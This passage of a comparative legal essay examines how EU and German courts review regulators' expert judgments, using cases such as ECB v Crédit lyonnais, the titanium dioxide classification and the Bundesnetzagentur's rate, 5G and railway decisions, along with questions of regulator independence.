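In Emiliou's view, an error is manifest if the authority's conclusion falls outside the range that the facts and evidence reasonably allow, even if it takes an expert report to prove it. He thought the word "manifest" unfortunate because an ordinary reader would take it to mean obvious, and a serious but well-hidden mistake would then survive review. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights guarantees an effective remedy and does not limit it to blatant violations.

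The applicant has a heavy burden of proof. Lexxion's *The Extent of the Discretion of the European Commission*, a commentary on state aid, explains that the applicant must show that the Commission could not have reached the conclusion it did, not just that someone else could have reached a different one.

Emiliou also objected to authorities calling every difficult question "complex". A fact can take specialists months to establish and still be either true or false, and he thought this difficulty was "no excuse for inertia or superficiality" by judges. Deference begins where well-informed people could reasonably disagree, for instance because the answer depends on a model or a value judgment. How much judges defer then depends on the wording of the law, how seriously the decision affects someone's rights, and whether it concerns the future or the past. He doubted that anyone could turn this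 into a simple test.

### Crédit lyonnais and the other 34 per cent

The Court of Justice of the European Union's judgment in *ECB v Crédit lyonnais* (2023) is the clearest guide to the limits of judges' review. It concerned the leverage ratio, a bank's capital divided by its total exposures, which are roughly everything it has lent, invested or promised. A bank with €4 billion of capital and €100 billion of exposures has a ratio of 4 per cent. If it may exclude €20 billion of those exposures, the ratio rises to 5 per cent without any new capital.

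French banks wanted to exclude some exposures that they had not chosen. Millions of people in France keep savings in passbook accounts whose terms the state sets, and banks must pass part of the money to a public institution, the Caisse des dépôts et consignations (CDC). The bank's resulting claim on the CDC counts as an exposure. EU rules said that supervisors "may permit" a bank to exclude such claims if they met three conditions.

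The ECB refused six French banking groups an exemption in 2016, and the General Court annulled all six refusals in 2018. As Magliari recounts, some of the ECB's reasons would have applied to every bank that could apply, which would have made the exemption useless. The ECB had also worried about a run on the banks without examining how likely one was for the kind of savings involved.

Crédit agricole applied again. In 2019 the ECB let the group exclude all its claims on the CDC, except at one subsidiary, Crédit lyonnais, which could exclude only 66 per cent. The ECB was concerned that savers can withdraw their money at once, while the CDC might take up to ten days to repay the bank. In recent crises, customers had withdrawn between 10 and 30 per cent of a bank's deposits in under five days. A bank waiting for repayment might have to sell assets quickly at low prices, in a fire sale. Crédit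 lyonnais was also outside the group's mutual support scheme, and its claims on the CDC had grown from 134 per cent of its core capital in 2015 to 231 per cent in 2018.

In 2021 the General Court annulled the ECB's refusal of the other 34 per cent. It found that French savers treat these accounts as a refuge and tend to put more money into them during a crisis. The state guarantees the savings twice over, and the bank cannot make risky investments with money it must transfer to the CDC. The ECB's example of a fast run involved ordinary deposits, which have none of these features.

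The ECB appealed and won. In paragraphs 55 to 57, the Court of Justice set out what judges may check:

- whether the facts are right, and whether the authority misused its powers;
- whether the evidence is reliable, consistent and complete, and can support the conclusion;
- whether the authority examined everything relevant carefully and impartially;
- whether the assessment contains a manifest error.

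EU judges may not replace the authority's assessment with their own. The General Court had quoted much the same rules, but the Court of Justice explained in paragraphs 65 to 74 how the General Court had broken them.

The General Court had not found any of the ECB's facts to be wrong. Savers could withdraw freely, and the bank had to pay them before the CDC paid it. The ECB had also considered the guarantee and the ease of withdrawal, the features that were supposed to make the savings safe, so it had not left out anything important. The General Court had weighed the same factors and decided that safety outweighed the risk of withdrawals. In the Court of Justice's view, the General Court had made its own assessment of the risk without showing that the ECB's was manifestly wrong.

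So a court may annul an ECB decision if the ECB overlooks the guarantee, or assumes that the CDC takes forty days to pay when it takes ten, but not because the ECB gave the guarantee too little weight. The distinction is clear enough for omissions and wrong numbers. It is much less clear when a court asks whether evidence "can support" a conclusion, since the General Court could reasonably have believed that it was answering that question.

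Emiliou, who had advised the Court to rule for the ECB, gave the best reason to think the ECB's view was at least defensible. A savings account can be perfectly safe even if the bank offering it is not, so a saver worried about Crédit lyonnais can move the money into the same kind of account at another bank. The General Court had not answered this point. Emiliou also doubted that savers watching bank queues on television would reason calmly about guarantees, and mentioned his own experience of the crisis in Cyprus in 2012 and 2013.

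The Court was less convincing about the bank run example. Emiliou accepted that the ECB had not explained it clearly, and the ECB had admitted that no recent run had involved savings like these. He thought the example showed only how fast a run can go, and he thought a supervisor need not wait for a risk to materialise. That is fair, but the Court could have asked the ECB for some evidence about savers with a state guarantee without choosing the percentage itself. The Court may have asked too little of a regulator acting early, even if the Indian judges in the cryptocurrency case asked too much.

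According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *The Court confirms the ECB's refusal to exclude* (2023), the judges examined the bank's remaining arguments themselves rather than sending the case back, found no manifest error and confirmed the refusal. By then EU lawmakers had changed the rule. Since June 2021, a bank "may exclude" such exposures if they meet the conditions, and the ECB no longer decides how much the bank can exclude.

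### Twenty rats and a white pigment

Rulings in 2025 pulled in both directions, though they mostly kept to the line between omissions and judgments of weight.

In 2019 the Commission classified certain powders of titanium dioxide, a white pigment used in paint, medicines and toys, as suspected of causing cancer when inhaled. It relied on an opinion from the risk committee of the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA), which had drawn on a study of how the particles overload the lungs. The committee had calculated the overload from the density of the particles. But tiny particles of titanium dioxide tend to clump together, and the gaps in the clumps mean that the same weight takes up more room. The General Court held that the committee had used an unsuitable density, and annulled the classification.

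In August 2025 the Court of Justice held that the General Court had gone too far, because choosing the right density was a scientific question. It still upheld the annulment because the committee had not considered all the relevant factors when it assessed the study, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *The Court of Justice upholds the annulment of the classification* (2025). The committee had left out the effect of clumping. Advocate General Tamara Ćapeta had also concluded that the General Court overstepped, but the final ruling departed from her opinion, according to a commentary on Mondaq.

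Antoine Bailleux, a legal scholar, criticised the Court for relying on conceptual distinctions that reveal its reluctance to carry out a genuine review for manifest error. He has a point, because saying that the committee used the wrong density is nearly the same as saying that it did not consider whether clumping affects the density. But under the General Court's reasoning, the committee would have had to give up its figure, whereas under the Court of Justice's, it can keep the figure if it considers clumping and gives a good scientific reason.

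*Nouryon*, decided in November 2025, involved a simple factual error. ECHA had ordered several companies to carry out a further study of whether a chemical harms reproduction, partly because an earlier test had found enlarged thyroid tissue in treated rats. Its board of appeal upheld the order, reporting that the same effect had appeared in one of the twenty untreated rats, when it had appeared in eight. The error greatly weakened the comparison between treated and untreated rats, and the General Court annulled the decision in part. Any careful reader of the file could have found the mistake, which is a good argument for having courts check the evidence.

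On the same day, the court ruled against the Commission over three pesticides, including glyphosate. The Commission had repeatedly extended their approvals while it worked through overdue reassessments. The judges held that it could not do this automatically and had to work out how much time each reassessment needed. They also found that in two of the cases it had not properly analysed whether the manufacturer had contributed to the delay.

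The ECB did better that day in a case about a family-owned German bank. It had stopped a woman from taking over her husband's controlling share because it had serious doubts about his reputation and thought he would influence the bank through her. Germany's financial regulator had proposed allowing the transfer. The court found no manifest error in the ECB's analysis of who would control the bank, partly because the woman had not produced evidence against it. The court was also lenient about the ECB's mishandling of the paperwork. It accepted an internal note of reasons that the ECB had sent ten days after the decision, since the decision mentioned the note and she could have asked for it.

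### When judges choose the number

EU judges can go much further when they review fines. Where legislation gives them unlimited jurisdiction, they may cancel, reduce or increase a fine, replacing the authority's figure with their own. This is close to a merits appeal, but only on the amount of the fine. Human rights law explains much of the difference. The European Court of Human Rights has treated large competition fines as similar to criminal penalties, and anyone facing such a penalty is entitled to a court that can fully review it.

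In 2009, for example, the Commission fined Intel €1.06 billion for trying to shut its rival AMD out of the market for computer processors. The EU courts eventually annulled most of that decision. In 2023 the Commission set a new fine of about €376 million for the part that remained, Intel's restrictions on the use of AMD processors by HP, Acer and Lenovo.

In December 2025 the General Court held that the new decision was lawful but cut the fine by exactly 37 per cent, to €237,105,540. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Microprocessors market* (2025) gives two reasons: the restrictions affected relatively few computers, and there was a twelve-month gap between some of them. LexBlog notes that the judges were not bound by the Commission's guidelines on fines and did not recalculate the fine factor by factor. Crédit lyonnais could fairly ask why judges may replace a fine that contains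 no error but may not replace a percentage in a capital rule. The usual answer is that judges know about punishment but not about bank runs. That answer is reasonable, but nobody explained why the court chose a reduction of 37 per cent rather than, for example, 30.

Expert boards of appeal, like the one that turned RWE and Uniper away, are another way to address the problem. Their members know the field and do not take orders from the agency's management. Aquind, a company that wanted to lay a power cable between England and France, asked ACER for an exemption from certain market rules. ACER refused, and its board checked the refusal only for manifest errors, as a court would. In March 2023 the Court of Justice confirmed that the board should have examined ACER's technical assessment fully, because it had the expertise to do so.

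Two months later, the same court reversed Crédit lyonnais's victory. The two rulings are consistent because judges lack the board's expertise, though *Nouryon* shows that boards need checking too. The ECB's supervisors answer to no such board, only to an internal review panel whose opinions do not bind the ECB. A bank that disagrees with the ECB about risk may therefore have no one outside the ECB who can decide the question afresh.

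### Does any proportionality test remain?

The Court in *Fedesa* can be criticised for reciting a test in several steps and then applying only one easy step. If judges ask only whether a ban is manifestly inappropriate, they need not examine whether a label would have worked, or whether the ban's benefits justified its disadvantages. Scholars have also complained for years that the Court reviews the EU's own measures more leniently than national ones, a difference the UK Supreme Court noted in *Lumsdon*. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court made a similar complaint in 2020, when it refused to follow the *Weiss* ruling on the ECB's bond purchases.

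Defenders reply that the courts constrain authorities mainly through procedural duties. In *Spain v Council* (2006), the Court annulled new subsidy rules for cotton growers as disproportionate because lawmakers could not show that they had considered what they needed to. The study behind the reform had left out part of the farmers' labour costs and had not examined the effect on the factories that process cotton. The Court did not decide that the subsidies were too low. Magliari similarly saw the 2018 banking rulings as evidence that "limited" review could be fairly incisive. Those rulings also made the ECB reconsider, and it gave nearly all of the Crédit agricole group the full exemption that it had refused three years earlier.

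The defenders are right about careless authorities, but their argument is weaker when an authority has considered everything and still goes too far. If the heater regulator ignores the cheap gas sensor, an EU court will probably annul the ban. If the regulator discusses the sensor for three pages and rejects it because it prefers to take no chances, the manufacturer has to show that no reasonable regulator could have reached that view, and proportionality review gives the manufacturer very little extra protection.

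Judges review a measure more strictly when it seriously interferes with personal rights. In *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014), the Court of Justice struck down an EU law that made phone and internet companies store records of nearly everyone's communications. It held that serious interference with privacy leaves lawmakers less discretion and calls for strict review, and found that the law went beyond what was strictly necessary. Courts rarely apply such strict review to measures that affect companies' profits. Emiliou counted it in the ECB's favour that Crédit lyonnais had only a limited economic interest at stake and could find other ways to reduce its leverage.

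## When do German courts accept a regulator's judgment?

German courts accept a regulator's judgment only if a statute leaves the matter to the regulator, or if science has no settled answer that a court could check. Otherwise, they normally ask whether the regulator's assessment was right, while EU courts ask whether an expert authority's assessment was plainly wrong. Statutes leave many decisions to the agency that regulates Germany's telecoms and energy networks, so network companies that challenge it get a review much closer to the EU version than most people who challenge German authorities do.

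The strict rule comes from Article 19(4) of the Basic Law, Germany's constitution, which lets anyone who claims that a public authority has violated their rights go to court. In an order about mobile phone networks, the Federal Constitutional Court (Bundesverfassungsgericht, 2011) explained that the article guarantees effective protection as well as access to the courts. Courts must therefore, in principle, fully review both the law and the facts. They also decide for themselves what a vague statutory term means and whether it applies to the case.

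German review would suit the heater manufacturer. An English court would mostly leave a dispute about the twelve deaths to the regulator, but a German administrative court must investigate the facts itself and can appoint an expert to find out whether three of the deaths had another cause. If the statute allows a ban on "dangerous" products, the judges decide whether this heater is dangerous.

Article 19(4) protects only people whose own rights are at stake, and it doesn't create those rights. Within the limits of the constitution, parliament decides what a company can claim from a regulator, and by limiting those claims it can also reduce what a court checks.

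### Conditions and consequences

German lawyers split a legal rule into a condition and a consequence. For example, if a company dominates a market, the regulator may make it open its network to rivals. When the regulator has a margin of assessment over the condition, the court accepts its view that the company dominates the market, provided the regulator kept within set limits. Exam grades are the traditional example of such a margin, because a judge who reads one script cannot know how the examiner marked the others.

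Regulatory discretion is the regulator's freedom over the legal consequence: it can choose and combine measures while weighing several statutory aims, such as low prices for consumers and enough profit to pay for new cables.

The Federal Network Agency (Bundesnetzagentur) has both kinds of freedom. It regulates telecoms, post, electricity, gas and railways. The 2011 order arose from its decisions about the fees that mobile operators charge other networks for connecting calls to their customers. Even when operators compete hard for customers, anyone calling a customer has to go through that customer's operator. In late 2005 the agency found that several operators had significant market power over these calls. The next year it ordered one of them to connect other networks and to get its charges approved in advance.

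The Cologne Administrative Court annulled the price control. In 2008 the Federal Administrative Court, the highest court for such cases, restored it. The operator complained to the Federal Constitutional Court that the judges had not reviewed the regulator's decision closely enough. In December 2011 the Constitutional Court declined to take the case but gave detailed reasons.

### What parliament needs before it can limit review

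Parliament has to grant the margin of assessment, either expressly or by clear enough implication in the statute. Regulators and courts may not create one themselves, because they would then be setting the boundary between their own powers. The Telecommunications Act expressly mentioned the agency's margin in deciding which markets needed regulation. It was less clear whether the margin also covered the next step, analysing whether competition in such a market was effective. The Federal Administrative Court had treated the margin as covering both steps, and the Constitutional Court found this acceptable, partly because the government had described the margin broadly when it introduced the bill.

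Parliament also needs a sufficiently weighty reason to limit court review of a regulator's judgment. In this case, the agency had to predict whether a market would tend towards effective competition in the longer term, and whether ordinary competition law would be enough. The Constitutional Court accepted that not every detail of such a forecast can be judged right or wrong.

Even with a good reason, parliament may not grant so many margins, or such wide ones, that courts lose effective control over a whole field. The judges thought enough control remained in telecoms, because a court still has to check whether the agency:

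- followed the required procedure;
- understood the legal term correctly;
- established the relevant facts completely and correctly;
- kept to generally valid standards of evaluation and did not act arbitrarily.

This is close to the list that the EU Court of Justice later gave in *Crédit lyonnais*. But EU judges use their list whenever an assessment is complex enough, whereas a German judge first has to find that a statute gives the regulator the margin.

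The Constitutional Court's reasoning is harder to accept where it says that the statute limits telecoms companies' rights from the start, so that a company is entitled only to a decision within the margin. On that view, a statute that narrows review also narrows the right, which leaves Article 19(4) with less to protect. The requirement of a weighty reason prevents the worst results, but the judges asked for little evidence of one and were satisfied that full review would be visibly difficult.

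### Is regulatory discretion a category of its own?

After finding market power, the agency had to choose a measure to address it, weighing seven factors listed in the Telecommunications Act along with the general aims of regulation. In 2008 the Federal Administrative Court held that this weighing could not be separated from the choice of measure, and it modelled the agency's discretion on that of planning authorities. An official planning a motorway, for example, has to balance noise, cost and loss of farmland, and there is no single correct route.

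A court still finds fault with how an agency weighed interests if the agency did not weigh them at all, left out one that mattered, misjudged the importance of one, or struck a balance out of proportion to their objective weight.

The obvious objection is that many of the seven factors are legal terms, which German courts would otherwise review in full. If judges treat them as part of the regulator's discretion, courts no longer review them in full, even though parliament never mentioned a margin. One reply is that a statute with a long list of competing aims implies that somebody has to choose between them. That is a fair reading of some statutes, but nearly every modern regulatory statute has such a list. The Constitutional Court did not settle the matter in 2011. It noted that the agency had planning-like discretion and found that the Federal Administrative Court had exercised enough control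 anyway.

A case about old copper cables suggests that the label matters less than the argument over it implies. In 2001 the agency approved the monthly fees that Deutsche Telekom, the former state monopoly, could charge rivals for using the lines into people's homes. The agency valued the lines at the cost of new ones. A rival objected that much of the copper dated from the 1960s and 1970s, and that Telekom had largely written it off.

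The Cologne court annulled the approval because it thought the agency had to use historical costs for cables already in the ground. In *Beurteilungsspielraum der Regulierungsbehörde bei der Entgeltgenehmigung* (2011), the Federal Administrative Court followed an earlier EU ruling and held that the agency could choose replacement cost instead. It still upheld the annulment, because the agency had never compared the two methods or considered how each would affect phone users, competition and investment.

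The agency said that it had considered these things without writing them down. The judges replied that a court can review how an agency used its margin of judgment only by looking at the reasons in the decision. They added that other documents could not repair a decision by one of the agency's ruling chambers, the panels that decide such cases. It did not matter whether anyone had objected to the cost model beforehand.

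The court classified the agency's freedom as a margin of assessment that bordered on regulatory discretion. It remarked that the tests for the two differ more in wording than in substance. Under both, the regulator must give a full and plausible argument about the matters the statute requires it to consider. This closely resembles US hard-look review. As under that review, the agency could in principle write the missing comparison and approve the same fees, although by then they had been out of date for eight years.

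Both tests are weaker than full review, so their similarity does not fully answer the objection about parliament. But it does mean a company gains little by persuading a court to call the agency's freedom a margin of assessment instead of regulatory discretion.

### How proportionality fits in

Germany's constitution, the Basic Law, requires every interference with a basic right to be proportionate. Article 12 protects the freedom to practise an occupation, and German companies can rely on it. Most of a regulator's orders to companies must therefore be proportionate, whether or not the regulator has a margin of judgment. British and Canadian companies have no such general protection.

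The Federal Constitutional Court (2014) applied the test in a dispute about an auction of radio frequencies. The agency had required bidders to prove that they could pay for the frequencies and for a network to use them. A parent company or bank could promise the money in writing, but a statement of intent was not enough. A medium-sized telecoms company that the agency had excluded from the auction argued that firms of its size could not meet these conditions.

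The judges accepted that efficient use of frequencies, free of disruption, was an important aim. An entry test helped to achieve it, because a high bid is little evidence that the bidder will use the frequencies well. The company suggested the milder measure of letting bidders in and withdrawing the frequencies from any that failed. The judges thought this would work less well, since the agency could act only after the disruption had begun. In the final balancing, they noted that bidders only had to show in advance that they could do what the winner would have to do anyway. The rules might exclude every small and medium-sized company, but the winners had to serve the whole of Germany.

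The lower courts had classified the agency's freedom differently, the Cologne court as a margin of assessment and the Federal Administrative Court as a freedom to shape the consequence. The Constitutional Court adopted the second description but still applied the proportionality test. It decided for itself whether milder measures would have sufficed, which the EU Court did not do for meat labels in *Fedesa*. Most of its analysis, though, concerned the statute that permitted an entry test. It dealt with the agency's own conditions in two paragraphs and did not decide whether the auction rules gave bidders enough legal protection.

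In the mobile phone case, the Constitutional Court called the interference considerable, because the operator had to do business with its competitors and could no longer set its own prices. It still found the order proportionate, because the agency would approve charges that covered an efficient operator's costs. The company therefore lost only the chance of high profits at the expense of other networks' customers.

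A margin makes the proportionality test easier for the regulator to pass. If the court has already accepted the agency's view that competition will not work, price control will usually look necessary. To win, the operator has to show that the order is too harsh even if the agency is right about the market. The heater manufacturer has an easier task because its regulator has no margin on the facts, and the court can find out for itself how well a gas sensor works.

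### What if nobody knows the answer?

The authorities refused two companies permits for wind turbines because red kites, a protected bird of prey, might fly into the blades. The nature conservation statute prohibited projects that significantly increased the risk of killing protected animals. The administrative courts found that scientists had no generally accepted way of counting the birds or estimating the danger, and largely accepted the authorities' assessment. The companies complained that no statute had given the authorities a margin of assessment.

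The Federal Constitutional Court's *Order of the First Senate of 23 October 2018* (2018) dismissed the complaints as inadmissible. The companies argued that scientists had agreed on a method, but they had not said so in the lower courts, which could have heard experts on it. The judges still explained what a court should do when scientific knowledge cannot settle a question.

A German court must first review everything it can. Whether scientists accept a particular method is a question of fact, which the court must examine fully, with experts' help if necessary. If they do accept one, the authority's assessment must be correct under that method. If they don't, the court asks whether the authority's method is tenable and whether specific objections seriously undermine it. The court also checks the procedure, the other facts and whether the authority had irrelevant motives. If both sides' methods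 remain tenable, the court may rely on the authority's assessment, provided it is plausible. The court does not have to commission new research, and there is no reason to think a judge would resolve an unsettled scientific question better than an official.

This limit needs no statute, because the court does not hand over any power to decide. Schröder's commentary on the order, *Auswirkungen ökologischer Erkenntnisdefizite auf die verwaltungsgerichtliche Kontrolle*, describes it as a simple, factual restriction on review, in contrast to the assessment power that the administrative courts had assumed. The distinction is useful because the factual limit disappears as soon as scientists agree on a method, whereas a statutory margin lasts until parliament repeals it. It may still make no practical difference to a company whose permit is refused.

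In the order, the judges also distinguished missing knowledge from value judgments. An ornithologist can estimate how many kites a turbine will kill, but applying the word "significantly" also requires a view about how much extra risk the law should tolerate. The judges said courts must generally clarify such a standard themselves, unless a statute clearly gives the task to the authority. EU judges tend to treat the estimate and the value judgment as one complex assessment and defer on both.

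The most demanding part of the order is addressed to parliament. If a gap in knowledge affects basic rights, parliament may wait a while to see whether scientists close it, but it may not leave authorities and courts without further standards "in the longer term". It must ensure that somebody sets them, at least in secondary legislation, for instance by creating an expert body to choose a method. In 2022 parliament put distances between turbines and the nests of red kites and other birds into the statute. The order divides the work sensibly, but "in the longer term" is vague, and companies had been litigating over the birds for years by then.

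### Does the Federal Court of Justice check enough?

Telecoms cases go to the administrative courts, but challenges to the agency's energy decisions go to the Higher Regional Court in Düsseldorf and then to the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court. The largest group of cases concerns the return that electricity and gas network owners may earn on their capital. The agency sets this rate because consumers cannot choose another network, and a small change in it is worth a great deal of money.

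In October 2021 the agency set the rate for electricity networks at 5.07 per cent for newer assets and 3.51 per cent for older ones, before tax. Several hundred operators, investors and network users had commented on its draft. Many operators sued because they thought the rate was too low. The Düsseldorf court accepted the agency's method but saw concrete signs that the result needed checking against another method, and ordered the agency to decide again.

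The Federal Court of Justice (Bundesgerichtshof) reversed this in *Eigenkapitalzinssatz V* (2024), the fifth in a series of rulings on returns on equity. The lower court must fully review the facts behind the rate, but the agency has latitude wherever the rules don't prescribe how to calculate the rate. A court may object to a recognised scientific method only if the method is unsuitable from the outset, or if another is so clearly superior that the agency's choice no longer complies with the statute. The agency could also rely on widely used published statistics without obtaining the unpublished data behind them.

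Udo Di Fabio, a former Constitutional Court judge, had criticised this approach in a legal opinion for the energy industry's association. The Federal Court of Justice answered that an economic model can involve hundreds or thousands of choices, and that regulation would become impossible if judges had to check whether each one was the best. This is true, but the Düsseldorf judges wanted only one check on the final figure. The better argument against them was that experts also had serious doubts about the other methods, so a second figure might only have led to more disputes.

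Lichtblick, a supplier of green electricity, challenged the same rate as too high. The agency had added 0.395 percentage points to the premium for business risk. Its own experts' figures supported an adjustment of zero, and the operators' experts had calculated up to 0.79, so the agency took the midpoint. An advisory board of federal and state politicians had asked for a higher rate. In *Lichtblick II* (2025), the Bundesgerichtshof found no improper pressure and held that the agency had given plausible and exhaustive reasons for the increase.

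Although splitting the difference between two sets of experts has little scientific basis, even when explained at length, it may be a fair way to choose a number when neither side can prove its own. The judges borrowed the requirement of plausible and exhaustive reasons from the administrative courts, so the two branches of the courts now apply much the same standard.

In *Eigenkapitalzinssatz VI* (2025), the Federal Court of Justice upheld the rate for gas networks as well. It had upheld the rates for the previous period in *Eigenkapitalzinssatz III* (2020), and in 2021 the Constitutional Court declined to hear a complaint about that ruling.

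A gas network operator brought another complaint, about a related figure, the yearly productivity gain that the agency expects from the industry. It argued that the Federal Court of Justice had cut back judicial control too far. The Federal Constitutional Court (2025) repeated that full review is the rule, but found the complaint inadmissible because the company had not engaged closely enough with the reasoning it was attacking. The Constitutional Court has therefore not ruled on Di Fabio's criticism, and until it does, the Federal Court of Justice's test continues to apply to energy companies.

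### Where the agency still loses

The agency's worst recent defeat concerned its rules for the 2019 auction of 5G frequencies, which raised €6.55 billion. Smaller telecoms companies had wanted the rules to guarantee them access to the big operators' networks. In August 2024, after questioning former members of the panel that had made the decision, the Cologne court concluded that they had given in, at least in part, to "massive pressure" from the transport ministry, the news site heise online reported. The court ordered the agency to decide again.

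According to the Bundesnetzagentur's *Electronic Communications Services*, the Federal Administrative Court dismissed the agency's attempts to appeal on 16 October 2025. That December, more than six years after the auction, the agency reopened the proceedings. *Re-launch for 5G proceedings starts with consultation on next steps* (Bundesnetzagentur, 2025) explains that the operators keep their frequencies until the agency revokes and reissues them. The court had found a serious flaw without deciding which rules would have been best, but the smaller companies had spent those years without the rules they wanted. In November 2026 the same Cologne court asked the EU Court of Justice whether the agency was independent enough to extend other frequency rights (Verwaltungsgericht Köln, 2026).

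A railway case shows how a German court can block a measure by asking two simple questions, without having to assess difficult economics. In July 2026 the agency told DB InfraGO, the Deutsche Bahn subsidiary that runs the rail network, to change how it allocates scarce capacity on lines affected by building work or diversions. If other companies wanted to run long-distance trains there, DB's long-distance business could have at most 60 to 75 per cent of the capacity.

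On 8 October the Verwaltungsgericht Köln (2026) suspended the order after a summary review. Recht & Politik's *VG Köln kippt Wettbewerberklausel für DB InfraGO* (2026) gives two of the court's reasons: neither EU nor German railway law provided a legal basis for the cap, and the cap was unsuitable because it would not give competitors reliable capacity. The judges therefore did not need to decide whether 60 per cent was too little for Deutsche Bahn. The ruling is not final.

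## Can a regulator be independent of ministers under the German constitution?

A German regulator can be independent of ministers, but the Federal Constitutional Court treats this as an exception that needs a good reason. The court also requires something to make up for the influence that voters lose, and it counts judicial review as one of the main substitutes. Judicial review in Germany therefore helps make an independent regulator constitutional, as well as protecting companies.

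### From the voter to the official

Under Article 20 of the Basic Law, all state authority comes from the people, and German judges interpret this fairly literally. Voters elect parliament, which passes the laws that officials apply and chooses the chancellor, and ministers can give officials instructions. Lawyers call this the chain of democratic legitimacy. If an ordinary federal authority banned the camping heater, the minister could order it to lift the ban, and campers who disliked the minister's decision could vote against the government.

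The Bundesverfassungsgericht's *Urteil des Zweiten Senats vom 30. Juli 2019* (2019), the Constitutional Court's judgment on the EU banking union, explains how independence weakens this chain of legitimacy. The court considers both who appointed an official and how the law and a superior's power to intervene control the official's decisions. Only the overall level of legitimacy matters, so strength in appointment can offset weakness in control, and vice versa. An independent regulator keeps much of its legitimacy because the government usually still proposes its leaders and it must obey its statute. German lawyers call the missing ministerial instructions an *Einflussknick*, a kink in the line of influence.

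Since 1959 the court has held that some tasks are too politically important to remove entirely from the government's control. It decides case by case which tasks these are, so the designer of a new regulator has little to go on, especially since the best-established exception, monetary policy, is itself politically important. The court accepts independent central banks because they protect the value of money better than politicians who need short-term approval. The Basic Law also expressly allows Germany to transfer this task to an independent European Central Bank (ECB). The court has refused to extend that permission automatically to other fields.

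### The banking union, strictly read

After the euro crisis, the EU made the ECB a bank supervisor and created the Single Resolution Board to deal with failing banks. Six people complained to the German Constitutional Court that the government and parliament should not have agreed to this. In July 2019 the court dismissed their complaints, but only because it read the new powers narrowly.

The judges found the ECB's independence as a supervisor worrying because it came on top of a monetary mandate that was already wide and hard to define. They accepted it partly because the ECB directly supervised only the most important banks. At the time these were 119 of about 3,600 banks in the participating countries, although they held 82 per cent of euro area bank assets. In Germany the ECB directly supervised 21 banks, and the national regulator, BaFin, was responsible for about 1,700. In the court's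 view, BaFin supervised these smaller banks under powers the member states had kept, rather than powers handed back by the ECB. BaFin's president said he was delighted that the judges had recognised these powers (BaFin, 2019).

The EU Court of Justice seemed to disagree. In May 2019, in a case brought by a German development bank, it had described the ECB's supervisory power as exclusive, with national authorities helping to carry it out. The Constitutional Court said that this ruling was compatible with its own view, which a commentator in the FIREU Newsletter found surprising. It could have asked the Court of Justice to settle the point but chose not to. Ludwigs, Pascher and Sikora (2020), in *Das Bankenunion-Urteil als judikativer Kraftakt des BVerfG*, described the judgment as the Constitutional Court acting alone.

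The judges had no objection in principle to agencies like the Resolution Board, but called them "precarious" from a democratic point of view. The EU may create such agencies only in narrow exceptional cases, and within limits that largely follow the Court of Justice's *Meroni* doctrine. The judges found the Board acceptable as long as its powers were not interpreted expansively. They also accepted that the Commission has only 24 hours to object to a plan for a failing bank, because the authorities have to deal with the bank between the close of the American stock exchanges on Friday and the opening of the Asian ones on Monday.

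The court then listed what made up for the missing instructions:

- Banks can challenge decisions in court, and in some cases can first go to an internal review panel.
- The ECB and the Board have to report to the European Parliament and the Council of national ministers, and answer their questions.
- National parliaments can also put questions to them and invite their leaders to a discussion.
- Lawmakers can change or abolish the whole arrangement.

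BaFin is now partly independent too. The finance ministry may not give it instructions when it acts within the EU system, but may do so on its other work. The judges accepted this partly because German courts fully review BaFin's decisions. They admitted that these safeguards only partly made up for the lost control. They said that everyone involved had to apply the safeguards with democracy in mind and make full use of the Bundestag's rights.

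Courts are a limited substitute for voters. A judge can stop a regulator from exceeding its powers but cannot make it change a lawful policy that the public dislikes. The argument for relying on courts also assumes that judges review decisions closely, yet the Constitutional Court acknowledged that the ECB had wide latitude as a supervisor, and four years later the *Crédit lyonnais* ruling confirmed that EU judges may not reweigh the risks. The lawmakers' power to change the rules is a better answer in theory, but the Council must agree unanimously on the ECB's supervisory tasks, so German voters who want to remove them need the support of every other government.

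### Independent of parliament as well

The European Commission sued Germany for giving its energy regulator, the Federal Network Agency, too little independence, while the Constitutional Court was concerned about regulators having too much. Section 24 of the German energy statute let the federal government issue ordinances on how to calculate the charges for using electricity and gas networks, and the agency then applied them. The Commission argued that EU directives reserved these decisions for the regulator. According to Chambers' *ECJ lawyer sees EU infringement of German energy market rules*, Advocate General Pitruzzella agreed because the ordinances had already settled so much of the method.

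Germany relied on the chain of legitimacy, arguing that the elected legislature had to guide the agency because network charges affect nearly every household and business. The Court of Justice ruled against it in *Commission v Germany* (2021). It held that the regulator has to be independent of the national legislature as well as the government, as White & Case's *European Court of Justice on Independence of German Energy Regulator* explains. The judges saw no conflict with democracy because governments or parliaments could still appoint the agency's leaders, courts could review its decisions, and the EU directives already set its aims and limits.

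This answer keeps a chain of legitimacy, but the chain runs through EU rules that are much less detailed than the German ones. The directives require charges that reflect costs and do not discriminate, while the German ordinances even listed how many years a network operator should take to write off a cable. Clean Energy Wire's *European court strengthens independence German network regulator* reported a warning from the law firm Becker Büttner Held that the agency could become a "super-agency" that made and applied its own law. The firm advises energy companies that had disputes with the agency, but the ruling did leave the agency with far more freedom.

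The Bundesnetzagentur (2021) said on the day of the ruling that it would have to change how it worked. At the end of 2023, Parliament repealed the government's power to issue the ordinances and let the agency set the methods itself. The old ordinances expire in stages, and the agency has been replacing them with its own rules. In *Aspekte der Unabhängigkeit der Bundesnetzagentur in einzelnen Rechtsgebieten* (October 2021), the Bundestag's research service (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Bundestages) considered whether the ruling also applied to telecoms.

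Companies can rely on a regulator's independence in court. This helped the smaller mobile companies in the 5G auction case, because the Cologne court treated the ministry's pressure on the agency as a violation of its independence under EU law, according to XM's *German regulator rebuked over 5G spectrum auction 'bias'*. A minister's phone call to a regulator is normal politics if the regulator derives its legitimacy from the ministry, but it can make the regulator lose its case if EU law requires the regulator to be independent of the ministry.

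### Two trillion euros of government bonds

In early 2015 prices in the euro area were barely rising. The ECB, which was aiming for inflation just below 2 per cent, had already cut its interest rates about as far as it thought they could go. In March it launched a programme to buy government bonds, mostly through the national central banks, including Germany's Bundesbank. Buying bonds pushes down long-term interest rates, which should encourage people to borrow and spend. By November 2019 the central banks had bought about €2.1 trillion of bonds under the programme.

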